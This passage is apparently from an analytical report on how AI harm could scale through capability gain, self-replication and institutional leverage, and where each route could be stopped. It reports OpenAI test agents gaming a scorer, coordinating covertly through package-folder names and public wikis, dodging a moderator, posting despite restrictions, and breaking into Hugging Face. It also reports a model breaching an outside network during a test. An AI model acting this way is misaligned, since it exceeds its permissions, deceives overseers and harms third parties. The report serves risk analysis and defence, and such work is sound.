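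This length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards, according to METR figures that Tadepalli cites. At the faster rate, it grows about sevenfold a year. By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. It estimated the length for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the top of what its tests could measure.

The faster trend is not good evidence that AI was already improving itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar acceleration in ECI to April 2024, around the time companies began to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that time, AI wrote very little of the leading companies' code. At Anthropic, it wrote a low single-digit percentage until the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

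Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of their quality. An earlier post on Redwood Research's blog included a guess that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code might still be less than twice as productive, because much of the additional code would have little value.

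The fourfold gain Anthropic reports is the median estimate from 130 research staff of how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. Anthropic also reports results from a standard test in which models try to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

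AI's judgement about what to do next has improved more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done. Claude Opus 4.5 made a better choice than the researcher in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview in 64%. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. Another limitation is that a separate Claude model judged the choices.

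In a more ambitious test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, aiming to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer well to full-size models.

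OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The company did not say what the share was, so the figure shows that its researchers were using AI much more, but not how much the research depended on it.

An outside estimate is lower than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly through the help AI gave researchers. Without researchers, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions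 to the most important parts of training.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher who writes code several times faster may still have to wait for experimental results and decisions. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and becomes four times as fast, the project becomes only 1.6 times as fast.

AI is therefore already speeding up AI research, probably by a lot. The evidence that this speedup could sustain itself without more chips or people is much weaker. The best estimates are close enough to the threshold for sustaining it that better data could move them to either side.

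### What one generation can change

A single new generation of models can matter a great deal, even without a self-sustaining explosion. The UK's AISI tests how well models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

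AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

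The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also consistent with a true success rate of about 75%. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so these conditions alone cannot explain the difference between the models.

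Other tests show a less abrupt change between the same two generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and on its medium ones from 15% to 30%. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite".

As a model's individual skills gradually improve, it can suddenly become able to complete tasks with many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 72%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the numbers would differ, but the effect is similar. A safety test that records only whether a model finishes might show only failures until shortly before the model can finish most of the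 time. Counting completed steps, as AISI did for The Last Ones, gives an earlier warning.

The next generation may arrive soon. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. Hacking also suits the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, because a program can check whether an attack has worked, which makes it easy to train a model on many attempts.

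### From ability to harm

The Zero Energy runs harmed nobody, because the network was a simulation. A model's abilities cause harm only when it acts through something, such as a computer it controls, a bank account or a person who follows its advice. A model that stayed on an isolated machine and communicated with no one could become far more capable without hurting anybody. A software intelligence explosion could also begin without hurting anybody, because it would initially change only files and programs in a company's data centres.

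For this reason, doublings of software efficiency don't translate directly into amounts of harm. Running a model on a tenth of the compute does not make it ten times as dangerous. It mostly allows more copies, which help little with an attack that none of them can complete. A gain of a given size matters much more if it gets a model past an obstacle than if it leaves the model just short.

A more capable model can cause more harm with the same access. On Zero Energy, the same security controls stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra. Companies routinely replace the model behind an existing agent with a newer one. If they leave the agent's permissions unchanged, an account that was fairly safe with the old model could give the new one a way into the whole network.

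## Do the three routes depend on one another?

Capability gain makes institutional leverage more dangerous when a company gives a more capable model an old agent's permissions. The other pairs of routes can also reinforce each other, though the effect is often much stronger in one direction.

### What each route needs from the others

Capability gain greatly helps replication. A more capable model succeeds in more of its attempts to copy itself. Better training also lets smaller models do the same job, and smaller models can run on more machines.

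Replication helps less with capability gain. Copies supply labour, but AI research also needs chips for experiments, and even two million hijacked television boxes would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100 GPUs. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about AIs that copy themselves outside anyone's control, also limits what replication can achieve. Its rogue AIs can improve themselves only through better harnesses and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and they remain far behind the models at leading companies.

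Companies and governments own most of the chips an AI would need to become more capable, so it would have to work for one of these institutions, deceive it or break into its computers. Working for an AI company is the easiest, because these companies already give models compute for research. The company can take that compute away, but influence inside the company would help an AI keep it, or could let the AI affect how the company trains the next model. Greater capability also brings more influence, since people give more work and authority to systems that perform well.

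Institutions can also give copies money, hardware and protection. A suitable GPU costs $1–2 an hour, so a business with an annual profit of $1 million could run 57 to 114 copies of Qwen3.6-27B all year without hacking any computers. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, cloud providers oppose strict identity checks because they earn so much from renting machines to rogue AIs, and some countries welcome the extra workers. Copies can also help protect influence. If a customer discovers one agent and closes its account, another can approach the next customer. However, each additional copy gives people another chance to notice the operation.

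### Could one route be enough?

An AI could replicate without anyone's permission, and it could plausibly spread around the world, as botnets do and as Palisade's chain of copies did on a small scale. It is much harder to see how spreading alone would cause a global catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti's figure for the damage from a worst-case version of the 2017 worms is on the order of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of annual world output. To do far more damage, the copies would probably need abilities or access that copying does not provide.

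Institutional leverage requires neither new copies nor better models. An agent that controlled several update channels like CrowdStrike's, or a country's weapons, might cause a catastrophe with the abilities it already had. The main objection is that few institutions reach everybody, and other institutions can usually contain the harm. Gradual delegation could eventually affect nearly all institutions, but it requires AI to become capable enough to replace most of the people who run them, whether people or AI systems do the research behind that improvement.

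Capability gain alone cannot cause global harm, because an AI that only becomes more capable has not harmed anyone. But a sufficiently capable AI could arguably obtain whatever else it needed, since it could copy itself reliably, earn money and persuade people to give it access. The more capable it became, the less access it would need. An AI slightly better than today's might have to control an important institution, while one far better than any person might need only an internet connection.

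Institutional leverage comes closest to being enough on its own to make harm global today, because the channels that could multiply the harm already exist. Capability gain could matter more in the long run, since it makes both of the other routes easier. Replication looks weakest on its own, and it mainly adds a large supply of AI workers, which can also come from elsewhere.

### The attack on Hugging Face

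In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

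ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents had access to the same store of software packages, and on the evening of 8 July one agent found that it could create folders there whose names other agents could read. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the folder names as a message board.

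Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct answer. But they had read a paper about the test and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not included.

The agents organised this work themselves. The one that had started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments traceable to this coordinator. The agents set up mailboxes, rules about who could change shared files and, eventually, cryptographic signatures to prevent impersonation. Some also agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, such as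 crashing their target program, because the results might help the other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it found a way to read private files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

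Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to this classification, 97 aimed to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 aimed to get task solutions or records of other runs, and 21 aimed to help other agents. Most had several aims, but understanding the scorer was the main one for about 60%. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These concerns very rarely stopped them, although one agent refused to take part.

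At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. It had missed an earlier warning. On 27 June, its staff traced unusual network traffic to agents that were using the package store as a message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop.

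OpenAI set the dates and questions the investigation could cover and could redact non-public information. Commenters in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised its narrow scope and argued that OpenAI had too much control for the work to count as independent. The investigators had only six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators could match messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The figures on motives are less certain, because they depend on a model's interpretation of the agents' reasoning and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

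### Growth without new copies

None of these agents had to copy itself. OpenAI had started all of them and was paying for their compute. At first, the number of agents working together grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes, compared with about 54 minutes for each copy in Palisade's chain. Joining was easy because an agent only had to find the board and read it, without moving any weights or breaking into a machine.

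The growth soon slowed. There were 76 agents after six hours, and many of those that joined later came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Such a group cannot exceed the number of agents that developers choose to run, and its developer can stop all of them. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents. That would not have been enough if copies had been running elsewhere. But a developer can stop its agents only after it notices a problem, and large AI companies run a great many agents.

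Coordination also gave the agents abilities that none had alone. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not observe the scoring. Some agents got around this by leaving behind programs that reported to the message board while the scorer ran. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. They are less sure how much coordination helped overall, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

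OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on the public internet. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, September 2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names, although one agent could have used several names. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged its agents had used the wiki to coordinate.

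The agents were doing research tasks that apparently had a time limit, and they left answers for one another. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first test edits to 11 May and the busiest period to the week after 16 June, when agents made about 13,000 edits. When the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach them last.

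Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators soon found traces of similar messages on more than ten other sites. The researchers who discovered the wiki messages think OpenAI had probably allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it. The agents got around this by using unusual commands that let visitors edit some old websites.

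This activity did little damage. Satter and Seetharaman describe it as closer to spam than to hacking, and the main known harm was the hours that DseWiki's operator spent cleaning up. It is more worrying that the messages outlasted the agents. OpenAI could shut down its agents, but it could not delete their notes from other people's websites. An agent that starts next week can use what another learned today, even if the earlier agent has stopped running and the model's weights have not changed.

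Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher who read some of the messages for Reuters, said they should add to concern that the greatest threat may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than a single superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to find more ways to communicate, which could make it easier for them to develop harmful goals of their own. Both concerns are reasonable, but these agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They came from one company and often had similar or identical tasks, so an agent gave up little by helping another. The two incidents are weak evidence about whether agents with conflicting goals, or from different developers, would work together as readily.

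### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Two models of combined growth make very different assumptions about where uncontrolled AI would get its resources. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* assumes that it would mostly have to rent, earn or steal them. This timeline branches off from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario of very rapid AI progress.

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, companies develop the first AI that can copy itself across cloud computers in early 2026. About six months later, somebody releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. People then send out copies with instructions to replicate, often giving them cryptocurrency to pay for their first machines. By November 2026, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running. About 70% focus on earning money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, mostly with resources from states, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% are destructive.

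The next stage combines all three routes. The US government deploys a much better model, Agent-2, for cyber operations. Some instances rent their own compute. A cloud provider or one of its employees notices, extracts the weights and sells access to the model. Most rogue AIs soon run on Agent-2, and by April 2027 there are about a million. The stronger model comes from an AI company, and governments and customers supply much of the money.

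Growing tenfold in five months means doubling about every six and a half weeks. That is much slower than the 53 minutes in Palisade's simulator, which assumed unlimited targets, whereas the rogue AIs in the scenario have to pay for compute and avoid being shut down. The author also argued, in a reply to a comment, that Agent-2 is so large that there could never be more than a few million rogue copies.

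The scenario was roughly right about when AIs would become able to replicate, as Palisade's experiments showed in May 2026. However, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of replication outside a laboratory. A few copies could be running undetected, but the scenario's population for November includes about 20,000 AIs engaged in cyberwarfare and 3,000 with destructive goals, and it would be surprising if nobody had detected even one of them.

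The scenario probably overestimated how many people would release such systems, how well the systems would survive, or both. The large groups of agents that escaped their developer's control in 2026 were ones that OpenAI was already running.

### EleutherAI's model

A 2026 model by EleutherAI, an AI research group, covers uncontrolled AI inside the companies that build it. It divides the work AI does to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative work makes successors easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes them harder to oversee and correct. Both pools can reproduce without any AI copying its weights to another computer, because each generation passes on some of its traits through training data, design choices and sometimes deliberate effort.

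Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative AI successors by accident, an effect EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AI look for misbehaviour and fix what they find, while uncooperative AI develops ways to evade these efforts. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so it predicts what happens each time the AI workforce doubles but not how long each doubling takes.

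A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. Let u be the uncooperative share of the work, k the leakage rate, and f the fraction of uncooperative work that developers detect and fix. Suppose that both pools reproduce equally well, that human labour has become negligible and that fixing a problem turns uncooperative work into cooperative work at no cost. The uncooperative share of new work is then

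(1 − f) × [k(1 − u) + u]

The first term in the square brackets is leakage from cooperative work, and the second is uncooperative work reproducing itself. Setting the whole expression equal to u gives the level at which the share settles:

u = (1 − f)k / (f + k − fk)

If, for example, leakage is 5% and developers fix 20% of uncooperative work, the uncooperative share settles at about 17%. Halving leakage reduces it to 9%, while fixing 40% instead reduces it to 7%. If developers fixed nothing, the share would eventually reach 100% however small the leakage, because in the model, cooperative work can turn uncooperative by accident but not the reverse.

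In the full model, the uncooperative share, f, can also change, because uncooperative AI gets better at evasion and misbehaviour can go unnoticed in more places as the AI workforce grows. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk, though it admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The share passes 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, which would be roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal if current growth continues.

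The result is sensitive to the inputs. Halving leakage or roughly tripling monitoring would keep the share below 10%, while slightly more pessimistic inputs would lead to a complete takeover. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, 35% of the runs ended well.

EleutherAI acknowledges many faults in the model. The most important is that it treats all the misbehaviour measured today as able to propagate itself. EleutherAI says this is not true now but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5%. The model also keeps leakage and reproduction rates constant, although a few traits that spread unusually well could come to dominate. It becomes unreliable when the uncooperative pool is large, because it omits open conflict between the pools and any decision by developers to slow down. The 25% figure therefore shows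 the consequences of EleutherAI's assumptions more reliably than it predicts what will happen.

The Hugging Face attack may be an example of the process the model describes. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model behind most of the attack while agents were already using an unintended message board. If training rewarded agents for answers they got from the board, the research model could have learned to look for such a board. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to investigate how training produced the behaviour, so this explanation is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

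The events of 2026 fit EleutherAI's setting better than the *Rogue Replication Timeline*'s, because the agents worked inside an AI company and used its compute, but we can't judge from them whether EleutherAI's numbers are right. EleutherAI recommends estimating a reproduction number for uncooperative behaviour through each known channel, including human misuse, poisoned training data, autonomous replication and the training of successors. Those estimates would let researchers compare the two kinds of growth directly.

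### Hazards that spread without the AI

An AI could also start something that spreads by itself, such as an epidemic or a war. The AI would not need many copies or lasting influence to do this, and switching it off afterwards would not stop the harm.

Starting such a hazard could still be difficult. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a terrorist group uses a small cluster of Agent-2 instances to develop a new pathogen, which takes months because the group's equipment is poor and laboratory work is slow. An AI acting alone would face the same obstacles and would also have to persuade, pay or deceive people with a laboratory. Starting a war might require less. In Critch's example, two countries require their officers to retaliate whenever an AI system reports an attack, so a single false report could start a war.

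An epidemic started by an AI is arguably a fourth route. Once it has begun, its growth depends on the pathogen and on how people respond, not on how many AIs there are or how capable they become. The disease would spread the same way if the first infections had come from a laboratory accident or an animal. Someone who watched only for replication, institutional leverage and capability gain could miss the most important part of the growth in harm.

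The counterargument is that this growth is nothing new. Epidemiologists already model epidemics, and the AI still needs enough capability or access to start one. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, the AI would mainly raise c, the probability that a catastrophe begins, while g, the probability that it becomes global, would depend mostly on the hazard.

That separation holds only if the AI does nothing more after the epidemic starts. An AI that remained active could interfere with the response, for example by disabling hospital computers or spreading false medical advice. Suppose public health measures would have reduced R from 2.5 to 0.9, ending the epidemic. If interference kept R at 1.1, the epidemic would continue to grow. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, destructive AIs attack disaster relief operations, which are poorly defended because human attackers usually leave them alone.

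A list of ways AI could cause a global catastrophe should therefore include hazards that it triggers, such as an epidemic or war. To estimate how far such a hazard would spread, researchers would need to model both the hazard itself and anything the AI did to keep people from stopping it.

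## How do the routes differ from epidemics and physical disasters, and where could each be stopped?

People have many chances to slow an epidemic, but an asteroid impact leaves them almost none. The routes by which harm from AI could grow differ just as much in how many chances they leave people to intervene. The table divides institutional leverage into a fast form, like the failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, and a slow form, in which institutions hand decisions to AI over years.

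| | What multiplies | Pattern of growth | Ceiling | Early warning | Reaction to countermeasures | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Infections | Exponential, then slower | Susceptible people | Often weeks, from early cases | None deliberate, though the pathogen may evolve | Cascading |
| Physical disaster | Nothing | One release of energy, then decay | Energy released | None from early damage | None | Large |
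| Replication | Working copies of an AI | Exponential at first if R is above 1 | Machines the copies can use, or money to rent them | Good if copies are careless, poor if they hide | Copies may hide, move or change methods | Cascading, or large if hidden |
| Fast institutional leverage | Effects of each action | A few big jumps | Reach of the institution | Hours at most, often none | None in an accident, but an agent may conceal or resist | Leverage |
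| Slow institutional leverage | Decisions delegated to AI | Gradual and uneven | All the decisions institutions make | Years, but hard to interpret | People who benefit may resist | Cascading |
| Capability gain | Abilities of AI systems | Slowing, steady or accelerating | Compute and the limits of software | Depends on tests before use | A model may hide abilities, and rival developers may continue | Uncertain |

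The early warning for replication is one of the least certain entries. People would probably notice copies that scanned the internet carelessly, but they can miss a break-in by an AI even when they have a record of it. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that should have had no internet access. Anthropic didn't find the incident until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some tests that were also connected to the internet. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

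The owner of a hacked server would have no such transcripts to search. A population of inconspicuous copies that doubled every nine days could double 23 times in seven months if it had enough machines.

Slow institutional leverage would leave plenty of evidence as it grew, but people might disagree about whether the evidence was a warning. It also might not remain a cascade. If delegation did little harm for years and then thousands of institutions failed together, as in Christiano's faster ending, a slow process would have created the conditions for a leverage risk. Companies that profit from the delegation would probably resist countermeasures, even if no AI system did.

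Which class capability gain falls into depends partly on when people put a new model to use. If a company releases each model soon after training it, people can learn about the risks of the next model from small harms caused by the last, and the growth looks like a cascade. If the company keeps its best models for its own research, outsiders might first learn of their abilities from a very large harm. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had two successors to Claude Mythos 5 and was using the more capable one heavily inside the company. Internal use can also cause small accidents that teach something, but outsiders hear about them only if the company reports them.

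### Why the number of steps matters

Suppose that a harm has to grow a million-fold to become global. Two steps that each multiply it by 1,000 are enough, whereas growth by doubling takes twenty. If people have a 20% chance of stopping the harm at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability that it gets through n steps is

0.8^n

If people have an independent 20% chance of stopping a harm at each step, it has a 64% chance of getting through two steps and about a 1% chance of getting through twenty. To stop two-step harms as reliably as twenty-step ones, people would need an almost 90% chance at each step.

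If an agent hides and nobody notices it during the first 14 doublings, only six of these chances remain, and the probability that the harm is not stopped rises from 1% to 26%.

An agent that adapts can make later attempts to stop it less likely to succeed. Suppose it learns from each failed attempt, so that the chance of stopping it starts at 20% and halves at every step. The harm then gets through twenty steps about 65% of the time, slightly more often than it would get through two steps if the chance stayed at 20%.

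The chance of stopping the harm at each step can also depend on a single unknown. Suppose defenders have one detection method, with an even chance of working against this agent. If it works, it stops the harm 40% of the time at each step. Otherwise it never does. The chance of stopping the harm at the first step is still 20%, but the harm gets through two steps 68% of the time and twenty steps about half the time. The eighteen extra steps add little protection because repeating the method doesn't help if it doesn't work against this agent.

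Defenders can learn as well. When new versions of WannaCry appeared with different kill-switch addresses, researchers knew what to look for and quickly registered them. But defenders need time between steps to learn. Twenty doublings take less than three minutes at Slammer's initial rate and about 18 hours at the rate in Palisade's simulator. In both cases, a response team that needs a day to organise would be ready only after the twentieth doubling.

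The calculation also assumes that stopping one step ends the whole process. This is reasonable for a trading system with an off switch, but much less so for copies of an AI, because removing one copy leaves the others running.

### Stopping copies

People can slow replication by making each attempt less likely to succeed, for example by patching machines, or by removing copies sooner so that each has less time to try. Faster removal also reduces the amount of patching needed. In the example where copies last one day on average, R is 2.2, and under the herd immunity formula, patching 55% of the vulnerable machines beforehand would be enough to prevent an outbreak. If copies last ten days, R is 21.6 and people have to patch 95%.

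Owners of GPU servers could do the most to stop an AI from replicating, because there are far fewer of these servers than ordinary computers and professional staff maintain many of them. However, organisations left computers vulnerable to WannaCry for two months after Microsoft released the patch, and no patch prevents an agent from logging in with a reused password.

Police usually try to stop an established botnet by seizing the servers that control it. In January 2021 police in several countries did this to Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to spread other malware. They later used its update channel to remove the program from infected computers. Emotet was active again by November. A similar operation against the Toronto worm's GPU machines could cripple the worm, but it would work less well if every copy carried its own model.

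Governments would also have to agree on whom to act against. RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's paper on the exercise, identifies correct attribution of the attack as a key need for shaping the international response. A government that suspects a foreign state of releasing the agents will be reluctant to share what it knows with that state, even if both are victims.

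Compute providers could check who is renting their machines. This would matter most for copies that pay rent from their own earnings. Such copies might earn $3 an hour and pay $2 in rent. If most providers turned them away and the few others raised their prices to $3, the copies would have no money left to fund new ones, and the population would stop growing even if nobody shut any down.

Checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and providers with strict rules may lose business to those without them. An AI could also get around them by using a stolen identity or paying a person to open accounts. Even then, investigators would have a name and a payment to trace, which might lead them to several copies of the AI at once.

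These measures can help even if none of them stops replication by itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that slowing a cascade is worthwhile if something else can eventually stop it. For example, customer checks that only doubled the time between generations could give owners of vulnerable servers enough time to patch them.

### Limiting what one action can do

The most experience with stopping fast institutional leverage automatically comes from financial markets. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators tightened the rules for halting the whole stock market. Trading now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, pauses for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. These circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

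A pause can also make matters worse. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped. Pauses help most when people can use the time to find out what is wrong, and when waiting does no harm. Cutting off a faulty trading program meets both conditions, but cutting off the software that runs a hospital could harm patients.

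Releasing software updates in stages does a similar job. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, it would have disabled 85,000 rather than 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases files of this type in stages. This works against accidents because a faulty file usually fails immediately, but an agent trying to cause damage could write an update that worked normally until it had reached every computer.

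Companies can also limit the authority they give an agent. PocketOS would have lost much less if the agent's token had worked only for the test environment, or if the 48-hour delay had applied to deletions by programs. A limit has to cover the total as well as each action, because an agent limited to $10,000 per payment can still lose $10 million in a thousand payments. The agent must not be able to change the limit, and a program has to enforce it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had no effect because staff had to enforce it.

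Human approval is too slow to use for everything, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them. A company could require it only for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting backups, and let agents do reversible work alone. But an agent can sometimes reach an irreversible result through reversible steps. For example, it might change who receives an alert and later do something that triggers it.

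Using several suppliers reduces correlated failure. If 1,000 firms use one model that fails everywhere on 1% of days, all 1,000 are affected on those days. If the firms are split equally among four models that each fail independently on 1% of days, at least one model fails on about 4% of days, but usually only 250 firms are affected. The average harm is the same, but the other 750 firms can help those affected.

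Having a variety of suppliers is less useful against a deliberate attack, because four suppliers give an attacker four possible ways in. If one successful break-in is enough to cause irreversible harm, adding suppliers could increase the risk. The four may also not be independent if they all use the same cloud provider or trained their models on much the same data.

When organisations delegate work to AI systems slowly, there is no obvious moment for a circuit breaker. They could instead practise working without those systems, which would preserve skills and reveal functions they could no longer take back. Such exercises cost money, so a company under pressure from competitors might skip them unless a regulator required everyone to take part.

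### Slowing capability gain

AI companies try to manage capability gain with thresholds. A company names an ability in advance, such as automating a large part of AI research, and says what safeguards or assessments it will require once a model has it. This gives people a chance to act before any harm occurs, but only if somebody can tell when a model crosses the threshold.

That has become difficult. In early 2026 Anthropic's models scored near the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show how much more capable a new model was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

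Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Such a threshold is not much use for deciding when to stop if experts can say only months later that it was plausibly crossed. The problem is probably getting worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

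Outside audits could make these judgements more trustworthy. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that independent experts should see the safety information that companies cannot publish because it would help malicious actors or competitors, and should then publish their conclusions. The company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

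An auditor with access to a developer's evidence may not be able to publish it. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This may be a good reason, since publishing such information would worsen the problem the audit is about, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

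Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, because bank supervisors have legal authority and METR does not. METR's reviews still provide information, since it has published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen, but they cannot make the company act on that information.

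Audits may also affect what companies look for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that holding people responsible for a risk encourages them to prevent it but also gives them a motive to conceal problems. An evaluator with access to internal records makes concealment harder, provided the company cannot end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

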